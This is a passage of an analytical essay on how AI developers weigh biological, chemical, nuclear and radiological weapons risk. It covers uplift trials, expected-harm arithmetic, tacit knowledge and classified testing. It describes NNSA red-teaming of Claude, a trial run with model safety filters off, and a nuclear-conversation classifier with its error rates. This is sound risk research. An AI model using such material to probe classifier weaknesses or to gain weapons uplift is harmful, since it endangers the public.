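The estimates above don't isolate the expected harm that AI adds, which is the damage from an attack multiplied by how much AI raises the probability of one. If AI raised the yearly chance from 1% to 1.1%, to take a hypothetical case, the extra expected damage would be 0.1% of $13.8 trillion, or $13.8 billion a year. That is a tenth of the expected damage at a 1% chance. Anthropic treats AI's contribution as a separate question, and says the answer depends on how much AI sped up or improved the attacker's efforts and what the attacker would have done otherwise.

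This kind of calculation depends heavily on the probability, which is very uncertain for novel weapons. Anthropic expects that a well-resourced group with such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. thezvi reports the odds Anthropic gave in August: a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts to make one, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or accidentally. Multiplying these gives between a 1 in 200,000 and a 1 in 500 chance that one group causes the catastrophe. thezvi reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same ranges would produce for ten such groups.

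If the damage is ten times $13.8 trillion, the high estimate implies an expected loss of about $276 billion a year and the low one about $0.7 billion. Both estimates assume the same damage, so the 400-fold difference comes entirely from the odds. thezvi thinks several of Anthropic's odds are much too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon gets used or escapes, and he doubts that such an uncertain model can justify a range that stops at 0.2% a year. He may be right, but a reader who trusted the low estimate could accept everything the company says about severity and still put novel biological weapons some way down a list of priorities.

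### Nuclear weapons are severe too

A developer that ranked weapons by severity alone could hardly justify leaving out nuclear ones. It could argue for ranking a pandemic above a single nuclear explosion, because the low estimate of deaths from COVID-19, 7 million, is about 42 times the high estimate for Hiroshima. That argument might appeal to a developer that worries mainly about small groups, which would be unlikely to obtain even one nuclear weapon.

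The case that biological weapons could do more harm is much weaker when the comparison is with a nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and crops would fail. Other researchers dispute how much soot the fires would produce, so the number is uncertain, but it is hundreds of times the toll of COVID-19. A single explosion could conceivably start such a war, so nuclear harm can also spread far beyond the first target, through retaliation and changes to the climate rather than infection.

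Most biological weapons are not in this class. A contagious agent with a high death rate might be, but anthrax isn't, and neither is any agent that causes only a small outbreak. Severity therefore cannot explain why a developer would set thresholds for all biological weapons but none for nuclear ones.

The developers don't really claim that severity of harm alone explains which weapons they focus on. In the *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes rules for governments to impose on AI companies, Anthropic lists biological weapons as a risk, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and automated research, but leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic says it chose risks where the harm is severe, hard to reverse and "plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems in the near term". A nuclear explosion clearly meets the first two conditions, so if Anthropic applied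 all three consistently, it must doubt that AI would do much to cause one.

In a footnote to its February 2026 report, Anthropic gives an explanation that is missing from its policy log. It says it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the report's analysis "for the time being" because knowledge speeds up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, while access to materials holds back the other two. It adds that it is working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks adequately. This argument concerns what AI can contribute, and it could be correct even if nuclear weapons were by far the most destructive of the four. OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons out of its thresholds, secrecy and physical barriers, are also unrelated to severity.

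### Anthrax and dirty bombs

The reasoning about pandemics does not apply to anthrax, although the 1993 comparison shows that an anthrax attack could still be terrible. thezvi accepts this and describes both chemical attacks and biological attacks that cannot sustain themselves as much smaller threats. Anthropic makes roughly the same distinction in its stated priority, which is agents with pandemic potential.

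OpenAI explains the danger at its upper threshold, Critical, by saying that a new agent as severe as those in the top class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could cause "millions of deaths". It describes that class as having high mortality and "ease of transmission". But the CDC also puts anthrax in that class, because an agent can qualify by being easy to disseminate even if patients don't infect each other. A model that helped an expert make something comparable to anthrax might therefore reach the Critical threshold without creating the kind of danger that OpenAI uses to justify it.

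At its lower threshold, High, OpenAI describes the risk that non-state attackers would carry out biological or chemical attacks more often, using known kinds of weapon. It doesn't mention millions of deaths there. More frequent attacks are a reasonable worry, but past attacks of this kind have mostly been small. Anyone who defends the High threshold with pandemic death tolls needs to show that these known weapons include ones that could start a pandemic.

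Dirty bombs raise a different difficulty, because a device that kills few people may still do enormous economic damage. OpenAI counts either many deaths or enormous economic damage as severe harm. Heather Rosoff and Detlof von Winterfeldt modelled dirty-bomb attacks in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. They expected tens or at most hundreds of later cancers, but tens of billions of dollars in losses from decontamination and interrupted trade. The threshold in OpenAI's own framework is hundreds of billions, perhaps no more than ten times those losses, and a worse attack might reach that threshold. The losses they estimated would already be well over ten times the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law.

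OpenAI therefore has a decent argument that most radiological attacks would not be severe enough to meet its own thresholds, but it cannot use that argument under the legal framework.

Biological attacks can also do mainly economic damage. Transformer points out that attackers could target crops, which might cause food shortages or economic instability. A crop disease can spread from plant to plant, so even a small release could do widespread damage without infecting any people. Comparisons that count only human deaths leave out this damage, as well as most of the harm at Goiânia.

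### A disaster without precedent

No terrorist has ever caused mass death with a biological weapon. The nearest precedent was the work of a state, Japan, whose army spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer, which also quotes Georgetown University researcher Steph Batalis as saying there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

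Sceptics can add that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of them attack anyone. The experts Transformer consulted in early 2026 also doubted that even the most brilliant virologists could use the AI models of the time to design a lethal, highly contagious pathogen that spread undetected. But one of them, David Manheim, found it very worrying that he couldn't say how far off that capability was, and models have improved since.

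The developers reply that a disaster can warrant precautions before it has ever happened. OpenAI writes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". It acted on that principle when it treated ChatGPT agent as High even though, according to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic similarly argues that the possible scale of the damage justifies acting despite the uncertainty.

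The statistics partly support the developers, because there have been too few biological attacks to rule out a rare catastrophe. Suppose there have been 20 attacks and none caused mass death. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials to get a 95% upper limit on the chance of an event that hasn't yet occurred. Here the limit is 3/20, so the record is compatible with a chance of mass death as high as 15% per attack. The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, and the developers worry that AI will make them different.

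But a short record is no evidence that the chance is anywhere near 15%, and the precautionary reply applies to nuclear weapons too, since no terrorist has ever set one off. If the size of a possible disaster justified testing for it, however uncertain the odds, developers would also have to set thresholds for nuclear terrorism.

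## Whether knowledge or materials hold an attacker back

A developer that sets thresholds for biological weapons but not for nuclear terrorism needs a reason to think AI would add little to the nuclear danger. The usual reason is that language models mostly produce text. A chatbot can explain a process, draft a plan or spot a mistake, but it can't supply uranium. It should therefore add more to the danger when an attacker lacks information than when the attacker lacks something physical.

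### The bottleneck argument

The physical barriers that OpenAI cites for nuclear weapons support this argument, because a terrorist without fissile material can't build a bomb, however much expertise a model provides. OpenAI's other reason, that the necessary expertise is classified, fits the argument less well, since a capable model could supply missing expertise. OpenAI may be assuming that a model trained on public text lacks the classified information. That assumption becomes weaker as models get better at deriving information that isn't in their training data, so the argument has to depend mostly on the physical barriers.

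Anthropic's footnote about access to materials covers radiological weapons as well as nuclear ones. AI would probably also add little to a radiological attack because a dirty bomb takes much less knowledge to make than a nuclear weapon, though Anthropic doesn't give this reason. At Goiânia, people contaminated their surroundings without knowing what they were handling. For radiological weapons, this is arguably a better reason than limited access to materials, because radioactive material is in far wider civilian use than fissile material and is therefore easier to obtain.

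Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting biological materials used to work as a "passive" defence, but that supplies have become cheaper and more standardised, so skill and know-how now make up more of what stops attackers. AI then lowers that barrier too. Anthropic thinks a good enough model could help an attacker more than the internet already does. Much of what is online is contradictory or wrong, and a website can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, whereas a model could sort the reliable information from the rest and answer the reader's next question.

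### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has both the materials and the knowledge, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having the other. The chance of success is then the product of the two probabilities. The numbers in this example are invented. An AI model raises the attacker's chance of having enough knowledge from 0.01 to 0.05 for each of two weapons. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting the materials for weapon A and a 0.0001 chance for weapon B.

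| | Chance of getting materials | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Weapon B | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000004 |

The increase for A is 5,000 times the increase for B, so the model would add equal expected harm in both cases only if an attack with B did 5,000 times as much harm as an attack with A.

Relative uplift is the same for both weapons, because the attacker becomes five times as likely to succeed with either. A flawless trial that gave volunteers all the materials and measured only whether they knew what to do would show fivefold uplift for both A and B. A developer that ranked the weapons by those results would treat them as equally urgent.

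The conclusion therefore depends on the 0.0001 chance of getting B's materials, which evaluators cannot measure by testing a model. If that chance were 0.01, B would need to be only 50 times as harmful as A. In the 1993 estimates discussed above, a hydrogen bomb killed about 19 times as many people as an anthrax warhead. At that ratio, B would overtake A once the chance passed roughly 1 in 40. A small group's chance is presumably far lower, so the conclusion holds by a comfortable margin, though the margin would be smaller if a single explosion could start a war.

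OpenAI and Anthropic don't estimate the likelihood of nuclear terrorism when they explain their decisions about which risks to evaluate, and specialists disagree about it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that Bunn in 2006 and Mueller in 2009 reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

The example also assumes that AI changes only what the attacker knows. OpenAI's description of the nuclear danger is wider, since it includes a model that helps someone get "access to" a nuclear threat without detection. Planning is information too, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-assisted planning will lower the barriers to catastrophic terrorism further as AI agents link the stages of an attack together. In the example, though, if AI also doubled the chance of getting B's materials, the increase for B would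 still be only 0.000009. Help with planning would have to raise that chance far more to change the ranking.

### GovAI's risk estimates

Righetti, who wrote his report at the research organisation GovAI, built a much fuller calculation of this kind for one biological scenario. He considers attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, and who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six factors:

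1. the number of people at each level of training, from laboratory biologists with doctorates to the general public;
2. the share of them who could do the laboratory work;
3. an allowance for those whom the police or practical obstacles would stop;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that, in a randomised trial, future AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete a demanding virology procedure. He also supposes that it helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. He estimates that, if nobody added safeguards, the number of people able to carry out the work would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

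The number of capable people grows elevenfold in this model but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable, who are mostly not specialists, are less likely on average to try. He also assumes that more science graduates would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. These assumptions about motive affect the result as much as skill does, but trials of laboratory skill can't test them.

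Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% a year rising to 0.6% with AI. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, so their estimates were hardly independent of it. Righetti's own range for the risk with AI is wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

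Anthropic cites this GovAI report to support its statement that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks. That is a fair use of the report as long as "could" is read as conditional, because Righetti estimated what would follow if AI passed certain tests and didn't find that any model had passed them. He also didn't make the same calculation for nuclear or radiological weapons, so his figures can't be used to rank the four kinds of weapon.

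*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a similar procedure for AI risks in general. Analysts estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, ask experts how a given test result would change each factor in that estimate, and combine the answers by simulation. Both methods depend on experts knowing how a model's test scores translate into what a person can do with its help, which only trials with people can check.

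### Planning trials

Early trials found little evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies. In the first, groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that the technology would spread dangerous abilities widely, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, included such a group in a study with 45 participants and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a test of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models but gave few details.

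In Anthropic's later trials, participants with only the internet scored 25% on their written plans, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, scored 42%. The contrast with RAND's null result suggests that models had improved a lot in the meantime, and Anthropic interprets it that way, but the two studies also differed in their participants and marking.

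Every participant in the Opus 4 group still made critical failures. These matter more than the average score of 63%, because if every part of a plan has to work, one fatal error can make the rest worthless. Anthropic says that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such errors than the internet-only group. A determined attacker might also find and fix some of them. In a separate exercise, biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would stop many attackers.

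Anthropic had set 2.8 times the control group's score as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 fell just short at 2.53 times, but the company applied the safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It keeps these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it is less clear which safeguards a model needs. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it means that the public evidence about human uplift comes from models the company has already surpassed.

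Newer trials haven't filled the gap. The latest, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared written plans by novices using the company's new model, Beam, with those by novices using another model, Kimi K3. It had only 20 participants, one of them a major outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because comparing two models can suggest which one helps more, but both could help a great deal and still score the same. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

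### Laboratory trials

Laboratory work is a harder test because participants have to carry out the steps, not just describe them. Anthropic ran an inconclusive pilot with eight people in 2024. It later co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention charity.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with those two funders. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of making a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,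 with their safety filters switched off. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, that comparison had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed without AI, about 14 would succeed with it, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the planned one turned out to be weak,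 the estimate is useful only as a hint.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People who get further in eight weeks might finish the work if given sixteen.

Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated how well novices would do without AI, and overestimated the benefit of AI by more. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, relied partly on similar expert judgement for his GovAI estimates. The trial is also a rough check on his scenario, which requires AI to raise graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, on tasks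 the researchers had simplified.

But the models in the study are old. Participants started with those available in June 2025 and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of stronger models, which seem likely to avoid some of the failures. In one task, for example, the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Other failures came from the users. Novices struggled to get good answers and may not have recognised bad ones, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for the most advanced AI.

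The trial also did not test whether obtaining materials holds an attacker back. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and chose their supplies from a list, so they didn't have to obtain or set up anything themselves. In the earlier example, this is equivalent to setting the chance of having materials to 1. Anthropic's claim that materials have become less of an obstacle in biology may be right, but this trial provides no evidence for it.

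The 2.5 times from the planning trial compares marks for a document, while the 1.4 times from the laboratory compares people's chances of completing a task. The two figures therefore do not show that about half the benefit is lost in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to practical work.

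### The dispute about tacit knowledge

Some scholars had long doubted that written information was the main thing attackers lacked. Both sides of the AI debate cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Peppin and colleagues cite it to support their claim that biological weapons require hands-on expertise, scarce materials, and an organisation with the staff to use them. Righetti cites it on how hard it is to adapt a procedure when it fails. Written instructions rarely work first time in a new laboratory, and a novice may not know which part went wrong. On this view, even a chatbot that supplied every published paper on a subject might bring its user little closer to a weapon.

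The record of large programmes gives this view some support. Righetti cites an estimate from the same book that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons. Yet Peppin and colleagues quote Soviet researchers as saying that everyone in the field knows how complicated it is to produce a new strain of bacteria. A beginner with a laptop, without a state's money and staff, would find it even harder.

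Peppin and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, want researchers to analyse the whole chain of events from a malicious idea to actual harm, because access to information is usually an early link. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 0.24%. If AI guaranteed success at one stage, that chance would rise only to 0.81%.

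The same arithmetic also supports the best reply to the sceptics. If AI raised the chance of success at every stage from 30% to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 7.8%, which is 32 times the original. Experts whom Righetti interviewed often compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes that let some attempts through. Weakening several barriers together can multiply the risk. The result of analysing the whole chain therefore depends on whether AI helps with one stage or with most of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares evidence across several generations of models, describes the uplift in biology as ambiguous, uneven and specific to particular stages.

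Part of the case that Peppin and colleagues made in December 2024 is now dated. They found no good evidence that chatbots helped people plan an attack better than the internet did, but Anthropic's later trial provides at least some. In December 2025 RAND published a paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey entitled *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Peppin and colleagues' point that having a plan is far from having a weapon has held up better, and they cautioned against reading their paper as dismissing the danger.

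Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies more directly that much tacit knowledge may be possible to put into words. His group wrote a test of practical problem-solving in virology that was meant to be hard for experts, and OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of them. He suggested to Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can store and connect those facts without that experience. This explanation is plausible for diagnosing a failed experiment, but less convincing for keeping a steady hand or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

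Hong and colleagues' results don't clearly support either side. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit skill. This fits what Anthropic saw in its pilot. Other tasks proved much harder than the researchers expected, including the one where the models gave wrong information, so participants still lacked explicit knowledge as well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a procedure seems to teach things that text doesn't, and people could already learn this way before chatbots existed.

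Experts consulted for a report by FAS (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, add that tacit knowledge makes uplift in biology hard to measure. Steph Batalis, the Georgetown researcher, told Transformer that it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge prevents biological attacks, because so few are on record. Potential attackers might instead lack the desire to attack, or competence at a late stage. Righetti cites an estimate that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The cult killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who studies these risks, thinks many more could have died if the group had worked out how to release it effectively.

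All this weakens the claim that knowledge is *the* obstacle in biology, but the bottleneck argument holds even if only a weaker claim is true. If, in the first example, AI made an attacker only 1.4 times as likely to have enough knowledge for weapon A, but still five times as likely for weapon B, the chance of success with A would rise by 0.002, which is still 500 times the increase for B. Modest uplift in biology would mean that the danger is smaller than the developers fear, but it would still rank ahead of nuclear terrorism, provided that materials are as hard to get as the example assumes.

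### Governments as users

A lack of materials may not hold a government back. A state with its own nuclear industry may already have fissile material or be able to produce it, and it can buy or build equipment that no small group could. In that case, the main reason to expect AI to add little to nuclear danger is much weaker.

States also start with more knowledge, so a model should improve their chances by a smaller factor, but the improvement can still be important. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has a 0.5 chance of getting the materials, and AI raises its chance of having enough knowledge from 0.6 to 0.7. The relative uplift is less than 1.2 times, which a trial might easily miss, but the chance of success rises by 0.05, more than twice the increase for weapon A in the first example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that states may receive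 less relative uplift with biological weapons, but that even modest improvements could matter more when a state combines them with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

There are decent reasons to worry less about a government using Claude or ChatGPT to build a nuclear weapon. A state's weapons scientists may know far more than any commercial model, in which case the chance stays at 0.6 and the model adds nothing. Few governments want nuclear weapons and lack them, and those that do face inspections, sanctions and the risk of attack, none of which a chatbot removes. A government that builds a weapon also won't necessarily harm anyone with it. And a state might run its own AI, or a freely downloadable model, beyond the reach of any company's safeguards. None of these is the reason the companies published, which was about materials.

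OpenAI's description of nuclear risk at least allows for the problem, because it also covers speeding up a weapon's development, which a state with materials and scientists might want from AI. Anthropic's position is harder to follow. The footnote about access to materials doesn't explain why the company dropped its short-lived threshold for help to state weapons programmes, since those programmes were the least likely to be held back by a lack of materials.

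The published evidence doesn't help decide the question. Anthropic, Reflection, and Hong and colleagues all studied what AI does for people without specialist skills. Righetti deliberately excludes states from his estimates and says their programmes need separate study. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which gives AI the most room to make a difference. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

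In biology, Anthropic has moved some way towards that view. CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, covers moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the company treated a strong result by its Mythos model on a biological design task as an early sign of the ability CB-2 describes, but not as sufficient evidence of it. Anthropic has no equivalent threshold for nuclear weapons, where well-resourced users matter most because hardly anyone else could get the material.

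## What can be tested outside classified work

If Anthropic set a nuclear threshold for well-resourced users, it would also need a way to test whether a model had reached it. Even a simple exam about a weapon requires questions, correct answers, people qualified to mark the responses, and permission to hold the material. A company can usually get all of these for biology, but for nuclear weapons it can get little more than some of the questions.

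### Writing the exam

Most virology knowledge is published in journals and textbooks, and the people who know the unwritten parts mostly work in universities, so a company can hire them as consultants without needing them to have security clearances. They write questions, debate the answers until they agree, and take the resulting test to provide a human score for comparison. If each question has a fixed answer, a computer can grade every later model's answers in minutes.

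A nuclear exam could begin in the same way, because much of the physics is public too. Public sources also contain basic information about weapon design, but OpenAI says the information and expertise needed to make a working weapon are classified. Outsiders can't easily write the most important questions without knowing which problems weapons designers found hard. They also have no answer key, and even a good physicist who has never worked on weapons may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

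An AI company could look for people who know the answers, such as retired weapons designers, to grade a model's responses, but they must still keep what they know secret. Even a grade can reveal secret information. If a model offers two solutions to a problem and the grader marks the second correct, the company learns which one works.

Testers without security clearance can test a model only on the public part of the subject. In an invented example, a weapons programme needs the answers to 100 questions, 60 public and 40 secret. Model A can answer 54 of the public questions and none of the secret ones. Model B can answer the same 54 and has also worked out the answers to 30 of the secret ones. An uncleared tester can ask only the 60 public questions, so both models score 90%, although Model B is far more dangerous.

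### Information that is secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing fissile material, is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Other US government information generally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

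The government tried to apply this law to a private citizen in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for the American magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works, and he said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after other outlets printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law can cover what someone works out from public information.

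A language model raises the same problem, because it also produces answers largely from public text. If a model combined unclassified sources into a correct answer about weapon design, the answer might count as Restricted Data even though nobody had leaked anything. The company would then have secret information in the logs of its own safety test. The law may not reach that far, but few companies would take the risk. OpenAI says its response to a dangerous nuclear capability would have to account for "the complexity of classified information handling".

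When a model does alarmingly well on a biology evaluation, its developer has reason to run a harder one. If a model did that well on questions about nuclear weapons, a tester without clearance might have to stop and contact the government.

Secrecy explains the shortage of nuclear tests well, but not the shortage of radiological tests. A dirty bomb involves no nuclear explosion, so much of what a tester would want to ask falls outside Restricted Data. Governments protect some information, such as the security arrangements for dangerous radioactive sources, but hospitals, universities and industry employ many radiation specialists who could write and mark an unclassified exam much as virologists do.

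### Where biology testing stops

Evaluators who test for biological risks also face limits. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing or producing biological weapons, and national laws extend the ban to companies and individuals. Biosafety rules confine work on the most dangerous organisms to a few specialised laboratories.

Because of these limits, testers use proxy tasks and have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons work. Nobody can check that guess directly, but virologists can at least read the test, compare it with published work and argue in public about what it leaves out.

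A responsible company cannot test the last step of either biological or nuclear weapons work. It isn't allowed to run the final experiment in biology, and the information it would need to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons is classified.

### Nuclear testing in the open and in secret

For the system card of its o1 model, published in December 2024, OpenAI used unclassified sets of nuclear and radiological questions and brought in nine specialists. It rated the model's overall CBRN risk Medium, but it based that rating on biology, judging that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Because OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data in the nuclear part, it couldn't assess some steps in developing a weapon, and it thought that a full assessment would require the US Department of Energy.

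A model that fails the public physics in an exam like this is unlikely to have worked out the secret parts, so the exam can still offer reassurance about weak models. It is much less informative about strong ones, and today's models are very good at physics and mathematics. Four months after the o1 system card, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its thresholds.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported the arrangement that November. NNSA experts, who already had access to nuclear secrets, were "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, which means attacking the system to see what harmful material they could get from it. They had permission to do the same with Claude 3.5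 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

This meets all four requirements, since the agency has the questions, the answers, the graders and a lawful place to keep them. But the results are kept there too. Anthropic did not disclose the findings to Axios, though it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The work was also slow by industry standards. The pilot lasted about ten months and covered two models, while a company can run an automated biology exam on every model it releases.

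### The 96% figure

The best-known number from the partnership measures how well a classifier works, not how much Claude knows. The classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, automatically separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA had written a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough to share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic built the classifier from that list and tested it on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right.

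FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company invented more than 300 prompts instead of using real conversations, to protect its users' privacy. These prompts also let the NNSA check the system without handing over classified material.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These three results give away something about the test. All the errors were harmful prompts that it missed, so:

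share of harmful prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the record of biological attacks, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because almost nobody who talks to Claude is building a nuclear weapon. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1.

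The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice, but its account gives no error rates for real conversations. Anthropic's example of a successful catch involves its own red teamers, who were testing Claude without knowing that the classifier was running.

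Outsiders can't check the list of warning signs or the prompts, which is reasonable because publishing them would help people avoid detection. The 96% measures how well the classifier identifies what a user is asking about, and the label would be the same whether Claude could answer the question very well or not at all. The red teaming might have shown how good the answers were, but Anthropic has kept those findings private.

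The partnership's work on radiological weapons is even less clear. NNSA official Wendin Smith told Axios that the government needed to test for outputs that could pose "nuclear or radiological risks", and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) mentioned dirty bombs in its coverage of the classifier. But Anthropic's announcement discusses only nuclear weapons.

### The break of February 2026

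A test that depends on the government can also end if the government and the company have a dispute. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

A week later, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that an NNSA spokesperson had told Exchange Monitor the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The review put the partnership in doubt, but Salem did not report that the testing had stopped. The order also cannot explain why Anthropic has no nuclear threshold, because the company published its new policy three days before the order.

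Anthropic and the Energy Department are on better terms now. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Anthropic among the firms supporting a department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page, the company is committing $150 million to the programme over three years, and in late October it also agreed to sell Claude to government bodies at a 40% discount. These commitments cover research funding and sales, not nuclear-risk testing, and it remains unclear whether NNSA staff kept testing Claude during the review or are testing it today.

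OpenAI has its own access to classified work. In January 2025 it agreed to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories, including some who work on nuclear security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review how the laboratories used the models and advise on AI safety. The deal was mainly about using the models, and advice on safety needn't include measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon. But it shows that a company can get its staff and models into classified settings. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside such a setting, which is a reason to work with the government rather than a reason not to test.

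The government may already be doing such tests. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The framework for these reviews is confidential, and neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra. If officials tested Astra's nuclear knowledge, the public record probably wouldn't show it.

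### Three biology and chemistry exams

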